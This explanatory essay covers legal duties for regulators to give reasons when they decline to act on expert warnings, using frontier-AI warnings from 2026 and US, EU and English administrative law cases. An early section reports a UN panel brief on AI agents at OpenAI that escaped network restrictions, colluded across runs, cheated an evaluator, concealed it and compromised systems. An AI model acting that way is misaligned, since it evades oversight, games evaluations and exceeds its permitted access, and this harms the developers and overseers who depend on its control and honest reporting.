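# Duties to Give Public Reasons When Regulators Ignore Expert Warnings about AI

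## What a duty to give reasons is, and why refusing to act often escapes it

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a public body to state why it decided as it did. Legal systems mostly attach it to decisions that take something away, such as revoking a licence, imposing a fine or ordering a product off the market. The duty is much weaker, and often absent, when the body does nothing. A regulator with the power to deal with a danger can hear from experts that the danger is real, leave the power unused and owe nobody an explanation. This is usually called regulatory inaction, a term that covers delay and failure to act as well as open refusal. Legislatures and courts have made exceptions in food, drug, environmental, financial and transport law. In 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began asking for government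 help in controlling the pace of development. Whether anything similar to these exceptions applies to frontier AI then became a practical question.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling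 with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. In November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed another statement about the risks Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

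The most official warning came on 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its first thematic brief examined an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. The panel concluded in the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable.

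Experts disagree about how much of this to believe. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it acknowledged in its brief that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, read the same incident as an ordinary failure of security and oversight. They say harmful shortcuts were to be expected because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They argue that corporate liability is already sufficient grounds for action, without any appeal to catastrophe. Other sceptics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, though Coxon denied that his own warning was a marketing stunt. A duty to answer does not require anyone to settle this disagreement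 first. A regulator that found Tucker and colleagues more persuasive than Coxon could publish that judgement with its reasons, which would fulfil the duty as fully as acting would.

None of these warnings legally requires a government to respond. Under the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days, and discusses its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the resolution does not require any state to respond to them. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, introduced the panel's preliminary report in July by saying "We can no longer say we did not know", but a government that knows of the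 warnings can still say nothing about them.

President Trump did reply to the warnings, calling them exaggerated and blaming "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. These could be called reasons, but no statute required him to give them, and a court would have had no standard by which to test them. The main US statute on administrative procedure binds agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that statute.

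### What sets the duty off, and who the reasons are for

A duty to give reasons most often arises when a decision burdens someone. A firm that loses its licence needs the reasons to contest the loss, so fairness requires the regulator to give them.

A formal petition can also trigger the duty to give reasons. In the United States, any interested person may file a petition for rulemaking, which asks an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The petitioner need not have suffered a loss. An agency that denies a petition filed in the right form with the right office must give reasons, which a court may then review.

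The remaining trigger is advice from a named expert body, and it depends most on the statute's wording. Some statutes impose an act-or-explain duty, which requires the official to follow the body's recommendation or explain why not, usually by a deadline. Departing from the advice is called an override, and the duty ensures that there is a record of it. The EU's AI Act has a related arrangement called the qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model that a scientific panel can send to the EU's AI Office.

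An expert warning as such, meaning a statement by people or bodies with relevant expertise that a specific danger calls for action, fits none of these. Coxon addressed his posts to the public. *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to "the U.S. government" but named no agency and no rule, so no official had a petition to grant or deny. The UN panel comes closest because it is a named expert body with a formal mandate. But its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes the brief as reviewing options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power "rather than issuing recommendations". Even if a law had required governments to accept the panel's recommendations or explain why not, the brief would have given them nothing to accept. Not making recommendations probably helps the panel's standing with states, but it also makes the panel easy to ignore.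 Anyone designing an act-or-explain duty for AI would have to decide whether the experts may, or must, ask for something definite.

Reasons also have different readers. Courts read them in judicial review, the examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, and can work from a file that few other people see. A legislature has wider uses for them, because it can question an official about a decision that was lawful but bad, and can then cut the budget or rewrite the statute. The public, including voters, journalists and rival experts, can use only a published rationale, meaning one released at or near the time of the decision. Rival experts matter a good deal in a technical field. If a regulator declines to act because it believes some safeguard works, they can test that belief, to which a judge would usually defer.

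Accountability here means that an official must explain their conduct to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. Giving an answer is only part of this. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI laboratories record who made each consequential decision and who objected. They argue that such a record provides answerability, but becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction, an institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction. They also describe organisations that log an objection after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that never had a chance to change anything. They are writing mainly about companies, but both points also apply to regulators. If a law requires an agency to post a paragraph on its website whenever it declines to act, the public gets an answer, but whether anyone can do anything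 with it depends on the courts and legislators who read it.

### The basic law in the United States, the EU and England

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default rules for US federal agencies. An agency that makes a rule after public comment must publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. An agency that denies a written request made in connection with a proceeding must normally give brief grounds. Courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion", and judges have derived most of the American duty to give reasons from that phrase. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court strikes down a decision that the agency has not reasonably explained, even if the agency had the power to make it.

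The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had repealed a requirement that new cars protect their occupants automatically, with airbags or with seat belts that need no buckling. It explained that carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach, and that too many people would detach them for the rule to do much good. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary. The agency could have required airbags instead, but it had given no sign of considering this. The Court held that an agency must look at the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

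The defenders of the repeal in *State Farm* argued that a court should review it as leniently as a refusal to regulate. The Court disagreed because a repeal changes settled policy and so needs a fuller explanation than doing nothing from the start might need. If the agency had never adopted the requirement, its critics would have had a much harder case to bring, even though the crashes and injuries would have been the same.

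Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on old court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, which the Supreme Court thought did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on the agency's own experience of such reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider it. This rule is the legal remedy for the kind of after-the-fact record that Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about, because officials cannot save a decision with a rationale they compose after they are sued.

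The managers gained little from their victory. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result, gave the reasons it should have given before, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. A duty to give reasons often works this way. It can force an agency to reconsider and to commit to its reasons in writing, but the agency is still free to make the same decision.

In the EU, the duty comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which provides that "Legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". It covers legislation as well as individual decisions, so it is broader than the duty in US law, where Congress doesn't have to give reasons for its statutes. The EU courts require enough reasoning for the people affected to understand the measure and for the court to review it, and how much is enough depends on the context.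 The article also requires an act to mention any opinion that the treaties made compulsory, although mentioning an opinion is much less than answering it.

Article 296 TFEU requires reasons for "legal acts". An EU institution that does nothing adopts no such act, so the article does not apply. Article 265 allows a court action for failure to act, but the complainant must first call on the institution to act, and the institution then has two months to define its position. A clear refusal normally counts as a position and ends that action. The complainant can then challenge the refusal itself, if the fairly narrow rules on who may sue allow it.

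English law, by contrast, places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, as the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in *Doody* (1993). The Lords nevertheless imposed a duty on the facts of that case. The Home Secretary had been setting life prisoners' minimum terms, sometimes against the judges' recommendation, without telling the prisoners why, and the Lords held that fairness entitled them to know. Courts have since recognised more exceptions, and statutes add many others. Some resemble the expert-advice trigger. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a planning committee had approved a large housing scheme in protected countryside after rejecting its own officers' advice to make the scheme smaller. The Supreme Court held that the committee had not explained its decision adequately and that the permission could not stand. The duty in that case came from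 environmental assessment regulations, but the Court also endorsed a common-law duty to explain in cases of this type.

English courts can also draw conclusions from a minister's silence about a refusal to act. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers complained about milk prices, and the minister refused to send the complaint to a committee set up to investigate such complaints. The Lords ruled that the minister could not use the discretion to defeat the purpose of the Act that conferred it. Ministers may still decline to give reasons, but some of the judges said that if they do, and everything visible points against the decision, a court may infer that there were no good reasons for it.

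### Heckler v. Chaney

The American law on refusals to enforce comes from a case brought by Larry Chaney and other prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma who had been sentenced to death by lethal injection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs for medical uses but not for executions. The prisoners wrote to the agency, arguing that this use broke federal drug law and that the drugs might well not cause a quick and painless death if untrained people administered them. They asked the FDA to require warnings on the labels, to tell manufacturers and prisons that nobody should use the drugs this way, to seize supplies from the prisons and to recommend prosecuting people who knowingly sold or bought the drugs for executions.

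The FDA commissioner refused, explaining that the agency's jurisdiction over executions was unclear and that it should not interfere with state criminal justice. Even if the agency had jurisdiction, the commissioner added, it could choose not to act, since it took up such cases only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. The prisoners now had the agency's reasons and wanted a court to examine them. A federal appeals court did so and ruled in their favour, relying partly on an earlier FDA policy statement about investigating unapproved uses of drugs.

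In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. The APA excludes review of matters "committed to agency discretion by law", and Justice Rehnquist's opinion presumed that decisions not to enforce fall into that category. He gave three reasons. First, an agency deciding whether to enforce has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and it is better placed than a judge to do so. Second, an agency that declines to act generally does not use coercive power against anyone's liberty or property, which courts traditionally protect, and it leaves no action for a court to examine. Third, the decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on a later case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, treats this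 resemblance as the key justification. The Court also found the FDA's policy statement too vague to bind the agency, and noted that it had accompanied a proposed rule that the agency never adopted.

The presumption does not hold where the statute tells the agency when to enforce. Rehnquist distinguished *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) on this ground. In that case, a defeated candidate for union office had asked the Secretary of Labor to sue to overturn the election. The labour statute said the Secretary "shall" investigate such complaints and "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation, and the Court required a written statement of reasons for refusing. The drug statute in *Chaney* gave the agency enforcement powers but set no conditions for using them. Rehnquist also left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that it amounts to an agency abandoning its statutory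 duties. If Congress gave an agency power to act against dangerous AI models and set no conditions for its use, courts therefore could not review most individual refusals to use it, however many experts had urged the agency to act.

There are good reasons for the rule. No regulator can pursue every violation, and a judge who sees one neglected case cannot see the cases the agency pursued instead. If every refusal could be challenged in court, the agency would have to use some of its staff to defend its refusals, and the complainants with the best lawyers would end up setting its priorities. Frontier AI seems a fair example. An agency regulating it would hear warnings about cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, lost jobs and loss of control from people who disagree about which are serious, and it would have too few specialists to investigate them all. Firms would also learn what they can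 get away with if the agency published its reasons for leaving a class of violations alone.

The main reply is that access to the courts is unequal. A firm that thinks its regulator has gone too far can sue and demand its reasons. The people Congress passed the statute to protect usually cannot do the same when they think the regulator has done too little. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed only with the result in *Chaney*, wrote that governments created regulatory agencies partly because a refusal to act can injure people as badly as coercion can. Unequal access also gives officials who want to stay out of court an incentive not to act.

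Marshall would have let courts review the FDA's refusal and would then have upheld it, because a shortage of resources is a good reason and the agency had put its priorities in writing. That seems the better approach. Scarcity is a strong argument against judges reordering an agency's priorities, but a much weaker one against making the agency state them, which the FDA did in a letter. Review takes more work than writing a letter, even when judges defer, because somebody has to assemble the record and argue the case, so the majority's worry about that burden was reasonable. But the majority's opinion covered only decisions not to enforce. Rehnquist noted that the case did not involve a refusal to make rules, and when the Court considered such a refusal in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), it held that judges could review the agency's reasons.

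## Massachusetts v. EPA: making an agency explain a refusal to regulate

Section 553(e) of the APA gives the right to petition for a rule. Section 555(b) requires the agency to deal with the petition "within a reasonable time", and section 555(e) requires it to give prompt notice of a denial, with a brief statement of the grounds unless it is confirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. Under section 706, a court can set aside an arbitrary denial or compel an answer that the agency has unreasonably delayed.

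Some people who can petition an agency cannot sue over its answer. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a challenger must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency's decision helped cause and that a court could help remedy. A petitioner without standing still receives the agency's letter but cannot have a federal court review the reasons in it.

### The greenhouse gas petition

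On 20 October 1999, 19 private organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit four greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles under section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act. Under that section, the head of the agency, the Administrator, "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The word "shall" means that the agency has to regulate once the Administrator finds a danger. But the section does not specify when the Administrator must form a judgment, or whether the Administrator has to form one at all.

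The petitioners cited the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and two successive EPA general counsels had said that the agency had the necessary power. Fifteen months after the petition arrived, the agency asked for public comment and received more than 50,000 responses. Meanwhile, the White House consulted the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in 2001 that human activity was causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and temperatures to rise. The EPA denied the petition on 8 September 2003, almost four years after receiving it. The Supreme Court opinions, available on FindLaw, describe the EPA's reasons in detail.

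The agency's main reason was that it had no power to act. It argued that Congress had known about climate change when it overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990 and had chosen research over binding limits. Congress had also written separate rules for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and the EPA took this as a sign that the Act's general provisions did not cover global problems. The agency also relied on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), where the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco under its general drug powers. The EPA argued that limits on greenhouse gases would have even larger economic and political effects, so Congress would have granted such a power explicitly. Finally, it argued that the only practical way to cut a car's carbon dioxide was to make it use less fuel, and Congress had given responsibility for fuel economy to the Department of Transportation.

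The EPA added that regulating now would be unwise even if it had the power. It cited the National Research Council's statement that a causal link between the gases and the observed warming "cannot be unequivocally established". It also argued that rules for vehicles alone would be piecemeal, would conflict with President George W. Bush's programme of voluntary cuts, research and new technology, and might weaken his position when he tried to persuade developing countries to reduce their emissions.

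The agency had explained its reasons publicly and at length, far beyond the brief statement that section 555(e) requires. The litigation was about whether the Clean Air Act allowed reasons of that kind.

A divided D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national environmental rules, let the denial stand in 2005. One of the two judges in the majority thought the Administrator could properly consider policy in reaching a judgment. The other thought nobody had standing to sue, because global warming harms humanity at large rather than particular people.

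### Getting into court

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four on 2 April 2007. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, based standing on one challenger, Massachusetts, which owned coastal land that rising seas threatened. He held that a state deserves "special solicitude" when it sues to protect its territory. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that American vehicles produced about four per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and new vehicles only a fraction of that. He thought it "pure conjecture" that regulating new vehicles would save any of the state's coast. Private groups cannot count on the same treatment as Massachusetts when they warn of a danger that threatens everyone equally.

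The government's lawyers could also point to *Heckler v. Chaney*, under which courts presume that they may not review an agency's refusal to enforce. Stevens distinguished refusals to make rules. They are less frequent, more often involve questions of law than of fact, and require a public explanation from the agency. They also follow from a petition that the challenger had a legal right to file. The duty to give reasons therefore helped to make the refusal reviewable. Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, objects that the Court never explained why these differences should matter. Choosing which rules to write requires the same weighing of priorities as choosing which violations to pursue, and neither kind of refusal uses coercive power against anyone. In his account, courts can review refusals to make rules because Congress gave the people a statute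 protects a right to ask for that protection, and the right would mean little if an agency could refuse on any ground it liked.

### Which reasons count

Stevens fairly quickly rejected the EPA's claim that it lacked the power to regulate carbon dioxide. The Act defined an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and carbon dioxide is one. The measures Congress declined to adopt in 1990 did not show what an earlier Congress had meant. Tobacco was different because the drug laws would have forced the FDA to ban it, whereas the EPA would only limit emissions, after allowing time to develop the technology and considering its cost. The Department of Transportation's responsibility for fuel economy did not relieve the EPA of its responsibility for public health.

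The more important part of the opinion concerns the EPA's second argument, that regulating would be unwise. Stevens objected that the agency's policy judgments had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. He did not call them mistaken, and wrote that the Court had "neither the expertise nor the authority" to evaluate them. The Act let the Administrator exercise judgment about danger, but this was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". Voluntary programmes and diplomatic strategy might be good reasons for a president or a legislator, but Congress had not made them relevant to this decision.

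After the ruling, the EPA had three lawful answers to the petition. It could find that the gases endangered the public, in which case it had to regulate, it could find that they did not, or it could offer "some reasonable explanation as to why it cannot or will not" decide. Scientific uncertainty would be a reasonable explanation only if it was so profound that the agency could not form a reasoned judgment about the danger, and then the agency "must say so". The EPA had said only that it preferred not to regulate while some doubt remained. The Act does not require certainty. Congress amended it in 1977 to endorse a court ruling that the agency should prevent harm even when it is not sure that the harm would otherwise occur.

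Justice Antonin Scalia dissented on both points. He argued that the Act limits the grounds for a judgment about danger but does not address the grounds for postponing one. He wrote that agencies regularly consider, and should consider, how a new programme would affect foreign policy and the government's other work. He also thought the EPA had met the Court's own standard by quoting the National Research Council's doubts at length, and he could not imagine what else the majority wanted the agency to say.

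Scalia's argument about the text is stronger than his argument about uncertainty. The majority did find a limit on postponement that Congress had not written down. Yet if any sensible policy reason could justify postponement, an Administrator who did not want to regulate could avoid the command by giving one. On uncertainty, the EPA listed many things that scientists did not know, but it never concluded that this kept it from judging whether the gases were dangerous. Other experts can challenge an agency that draws this conclusion much more easily than one that lists its doubts and says the time is not right.

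The Court left the EPA free not to regulate as long as it justified that decision adequately. Watts and Wildermuth (2007) made this point in their paper *Massachusetts v. EPA*, correcting the Chicago Tribune, which had reported the day after the ruling that the Court had ordered the agency to regulate. They thought the case broke new ground partly because the justices had examined the reasons for a refusal so closely.

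### The endangerment finding and its repeal

The EPA took more than two and a half years to give its new answer. Its staff prepared a finding of danger in late 2007 and emailed it to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. President Bush left office before the agency made a decision. In December 2009, under President Obama, the agency found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls this finding the direct result of the Supreme Court's decision. The agency then set emission standards for vehicles, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012.

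The EPA's 2009 finding made later inaction harder to defend. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit extended a pause in a case about Obama's limits on power plants so that the Trump administration could reconsider them. Judges Patricia Millett and David Tatel attached a warning to the order, S&P Global reported. They noted that the court had upheld the finding and worried that an indefinite pause would excuse the EPA from the resulting duty to regulate.

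The second Trump administration dealt with the problem by repealing the finding. It proposed the repeal in August 2025, received more than 570,000 comments and announced the final rule on 12 February 2026, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The rule also abolished every federal greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles, including those for model years that manufacturers had already built. According to Brasher and Malone (2026), in *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation*, the EPA now holds that section 202(a) covers only pollution with regional effects, and that the link between vehicle emissions and public health is too tenuous to justify regulation. It also argued that regulating vehicles would be futile.

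The first two of these grounds at least concern the section that Congress wrote, unlike most of the EPA's policy reasons in 2003. The EPA already made a version of the regional pollution argument that year, when it said that Congress had designed the Act for local pollutants and not for a gas spread evenly through the atmosphere. Scalia accepted that reading in his dissent, while the majority held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant. The courts must now decide how much of the argument is still open after the 2007 decision. The EPA is also in a weaker position than it was in 2003, because under *State Farm* an agency that reverses itself has to address the evidence it relied on the first time.

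Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal on 18 February, the day the government published it (docket in *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026). A coalition including Massachusetts and California filed its own challenge on 19 March. In April, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations asked the EPA to reconsider, according to Harvard's environmental law programme, EELP. In June, health and environmental groups sued over the procedure the agency had followed (Chemnick, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, 2026).

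In the main case, the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions on 22 April but put off any timetable for the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the challengers. On 29 July many of the challengers themselves asked the court to suspend the case for 30 days. Their motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), objects to how the EPA justified its claim of futility. The agency had first relied on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics, but in the final rule it substituted a new analysis. The challengers said that the methods, data and assumptions behind the new analysis had not been public before. If that is right, nobody could comment on the reasoning the agency finally used.

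*GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the litigation was still pending on 19 November, as was a separate challenge to the partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants. A victory for the EPA on the meaning of section 202(a) would affect future petitions as well as the 2009 finding. The agency could deny any new request for greenhouse gas limits on vehicles by saying that it has no power to set them, without ever having to address the science.

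### Refusals that survive review

The greenhouse gas petitioners won because the EPA gave the wrong kind of reasons, but an agency with careful lawyers can usually find acceptable ones. Stevens himself called review of these refusals "extremely limited" and "highly deferential", quoting a 1989 D.C. Circuit decision. The D.C. Circuit later showed how little an agency may have to do to meet this standard.

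In June 2010 environmental groups petitioned the EPA to begin regulating air pollution from coal mines. They said the mines produced 10.5 per cent of American methane emissions, and they described orange clouds of nitrogen dioxide near blasting sites. The agency refused in April 2013. It said expressly that it had not decided whether coal mines endanger the public, and that it could not afford to find out. The responsible office's budget had fallen 12 per cent in real terms since 2006. The office had 45 national rules to review or issue by September 2014, and opponents were challenging 15 others. The agency preferred to start with transport and electricity, which together produced more than 60 per cent of the country's greenhouse gases, while coal mines produced about one per cent.

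The groups argued that these were policy reasons for avoiding a scientific judgment, which the Supreme Court had forbidden. Judge Edwards (2014) rejected that argument for a unanimous panel in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. In 2003 the EPA had denied having any power to regulate and had cited goals outside the Clean Air Act. This time it admitted that it had the power and said only that other work came first, and that other work would reduce pollution more. The relevant section required the agency to revise its list of polluting industries "from time to time", which left the timing to the Administrator. The court would overturn a refusal like this only for a "compelling cause", such as a plain error of law or a fundamental change in the facts the agency had relied on.

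Edwards compared the case with *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008), in which conservationists had asked for emergency speed limits on ships to protect right whales. The fisheries agency refused because it was already drafting a comprehensive rule and did not want to act piecemeal. The EPA's 2003 objection to piecemeal action had failed. The cases differed because the fisheries agency was writing a rule under its own statute to protect the same whales, whereas the EPA had pointed to a presidential programme of voluntary measures.

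The outcome in the coal mine case seems right. An agency with 45 rules to finish should be able to address the sources of 60 per cent of emissions before a source of one per cent. But the petitioners asked whether coal mines are dangerous enough to regulate, and after three years of waiting and a year of litigation, they had no answer and no date by which the EPA would look at the question again. They did learn a good deal about the EPA's budget, information that may have been useful to Congress.

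Petitioners sometimes win. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2017), a passengers' group had asked the Federal Aviation Administration to set minimum dimensions for airline seats, arguing that larger passengers in smaller seats might not get out of a burning aircraft in time. The agency replied that seat size did not affect evacuation, but it relied on tests it would not release and on studies that had not examined the question. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to reconsider. The following year the FAA supplied more evidence and refused again. The passengers still gained something, because outside engineers could now examine the agency's evidence.

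On 1 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *McKinney v. Collins*, a veterans' law case in which the petitioner had asked it to overrule the part of *Massachusetts v. EPA* that makes review of these refusals so lenient. In the question put to the justices, which appears in Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins*, the petitioner called the right to petition "illusory" because an agency can let a request languish for years and then deny it for reasons that "utterly strain credulity". The Court's order sets no precedent and expresses no view of the argument, so the lower courts continue to apply the 2007 standard.

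Refusals based on a lack of legal authority have nevertheless become easier to challenge. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that says it has no power to act must now persuade a court that it is right. Courts still defer almost completely to an agency that says it has more urgent priorities, so agency lawyers will presumably favor that reason.

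### Not answering at all

Denying a petition exposes an agency to judicial review, so an agency that wants to avoid giving reasons is usually safer not replying. EPA took almost four years to issue its 2003 denial, and petitions about antibiotics in animal feed and the pesticide chlorpyrifos waited even longer, about a decade or more.

The law's remedy is a claim of unreasonable delay. Most courts assess such claims with six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called the TRAC factors, which Shapiro sets out:

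1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress supplied a timetable, it can give content to that rule.
3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider how hurrying one action would affect others of higher or competing priority.
5. It should consider which interests the delay harms, and how badly.
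6. It can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted improperly.

Someone who has petitioned about a danger to life will rely on the third factor, and the agency will rely on the fourth. No court has settled how much weight each factor gets. Shapiro quotes another scholar as saying that judges can use the test to support "virtually any conclusion they want to reach". In practice, judges tend to lose patience after about six years. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit tolerated five years of work on a rule, though it said this was at "the very lip of the abyss". In 2004 it found a delay of more than six years in answering a petition unreasonable. When a court loses patience, it often asks the agency for a schedule before ordering it to act, and it may later let the agency extend that schedule. Because a president's term lasts four years, an administration that dislikes a petition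 has a good chance of leaving it to the next administration.

*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) largely prevents people from skipping the petition and suing over an agency's inaction itself. Congress had required the Interior Department to protect certain lands that might become official wilderness, and a conservation group said that off-road vehicles were damaging them. Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires. Congress had let the department decide how to protect the land, so no court could order it to ban the vehicles.

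A petition avoids part of this difficulty because the APA requires an agency to respond to one. A petitioner can therefore usually hope only for a court order to respond, and the agency may then deny the petition. Anyone worried about frontier AI would first need to find an agency with a relevant rulemaking power.

### Would fuller explanations help?

Shapiro mainly argues that courts scrutinize an agency's failure to regulate too little compared with its actions. An administration that wants less regulation can repeal rules, weaken them or make no new ones, and courts are least likely to stand in its way if it makes no new ones. A court reviewing a repeal can compare the agency's reasons with the evidence it collected when it made the rule, while a court reviewing the denial of a petition often has little more than the petition and a letter. Shapiro counts 67 deregulatory actions and three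 regulatory ones across the federal government in 2017, and recalls that under President Reagan the workplace safety agency issued no new health standards for five years. He also argues that a statute creating a protective agency is not neutral between acting and doing nothing. In his view, Congress sets a minimum level of regulation as well as a maximum, but courts enforce only the maximum.

Shapiro would have judges examine refusals as closely as they examine new rules, while allowing for the thinner record. An agency that says it lacks funds would have to produce budget details. One that claims to have higher priorities would have to explain why the rules it is working on do more to advance the purposes of its statute. It could not justify a refusal by saying it is too busy deregulating. If the explanation were inadequate, the judge would send the matter back for a better one but would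 not rearrange the agency's priorities. He would apply the same standard to delays in answering.

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule would give agencies much more freedom than Shapiro would. They accept deference to an agency's decision to postpone, even for reasons unconnected with the statute, unless the agency is using the delay to evade an instruction from Congress. They rely on voters to hold the president accountable. Shapiro replies that few voters notice when an agency fails to write a rule, and that those who do must wait for the next election, after which a major new rule takes at least four years or so to complete. Shapiro's argument is stronger, at least for technical dangers, because inaction on an obscure risk is very unlikely to decide a presidential election.

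The worry about overburdening agencies, which also arose in *Chaney*, is harder to answer. Sharon Jacobs, whom Shapiro also cites, applies it to the work of writing the explanations. The coal mine case gives some support to both sides. The EPA's five-page denial letter, approximately, contained nearly everything Shapiro asks for, including budget figures, a count of pending rules and a comparison of emissions. An agency that already knows its priorities can evidently explain them without great effort. Shapiro adds that the duty would push agencies without a system for setting priorities to create one. But in the same letter, the EPA gave court-ordered rulemaking as a reason it could not consider coal mines. Earlier lawsuits had already taken some of the agency's time, and closer review would encourage more of them.

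Shapiro concedes that some loss of efficiency is likely but thinks it is worth accepting. He also concedes that judges might ask for more detail and then defer as before. These cases seem to justify a modest version of his proposal. Judges could require the kind of explanation the EPA gave about coal mines, with figures that outsiders can check, and still let the agency rank its own priorities. The agency would have to write a few more pages, but it could no longer refuse with just a sentence about limited resources.

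A duty to give reasons would do less about an agency that never answers. A judge can demand a good explanation for a delay but still has to decide how long is too long, and the TRAC factors that courts use to assess delay give little help. A fixed deadline for answering petitions might not solve the problem, because courts disagree about what a deadline means. The Tenth Circuit has held that when an agency misses an absolute deadline set by statute, a judge must order it to act. The D.C. Circuit has treated a missed deadline as one consideration to weigh with others. If Congress wants agencies to answer warnings on time, it will probably have to specify in the statute what happens when they don't.

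## Two American food petitions: antibiotics in animal feed and the pesticide chlorpyrifos

Two petitions about food show how much a petition's chances depend on the statute behind it. Health and environmental groups asked the FDA to stop farmers from feeding medically important antibiotics to healthy animals, and environmental groups asked the EPA to ban food containing residues of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Both agencies took years to reply, although their own scientists had warned of the danger. Both then refused without finding that the product was safe, but only the FDA won in court.

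### Antibiotics in feed, 1977 to 2017

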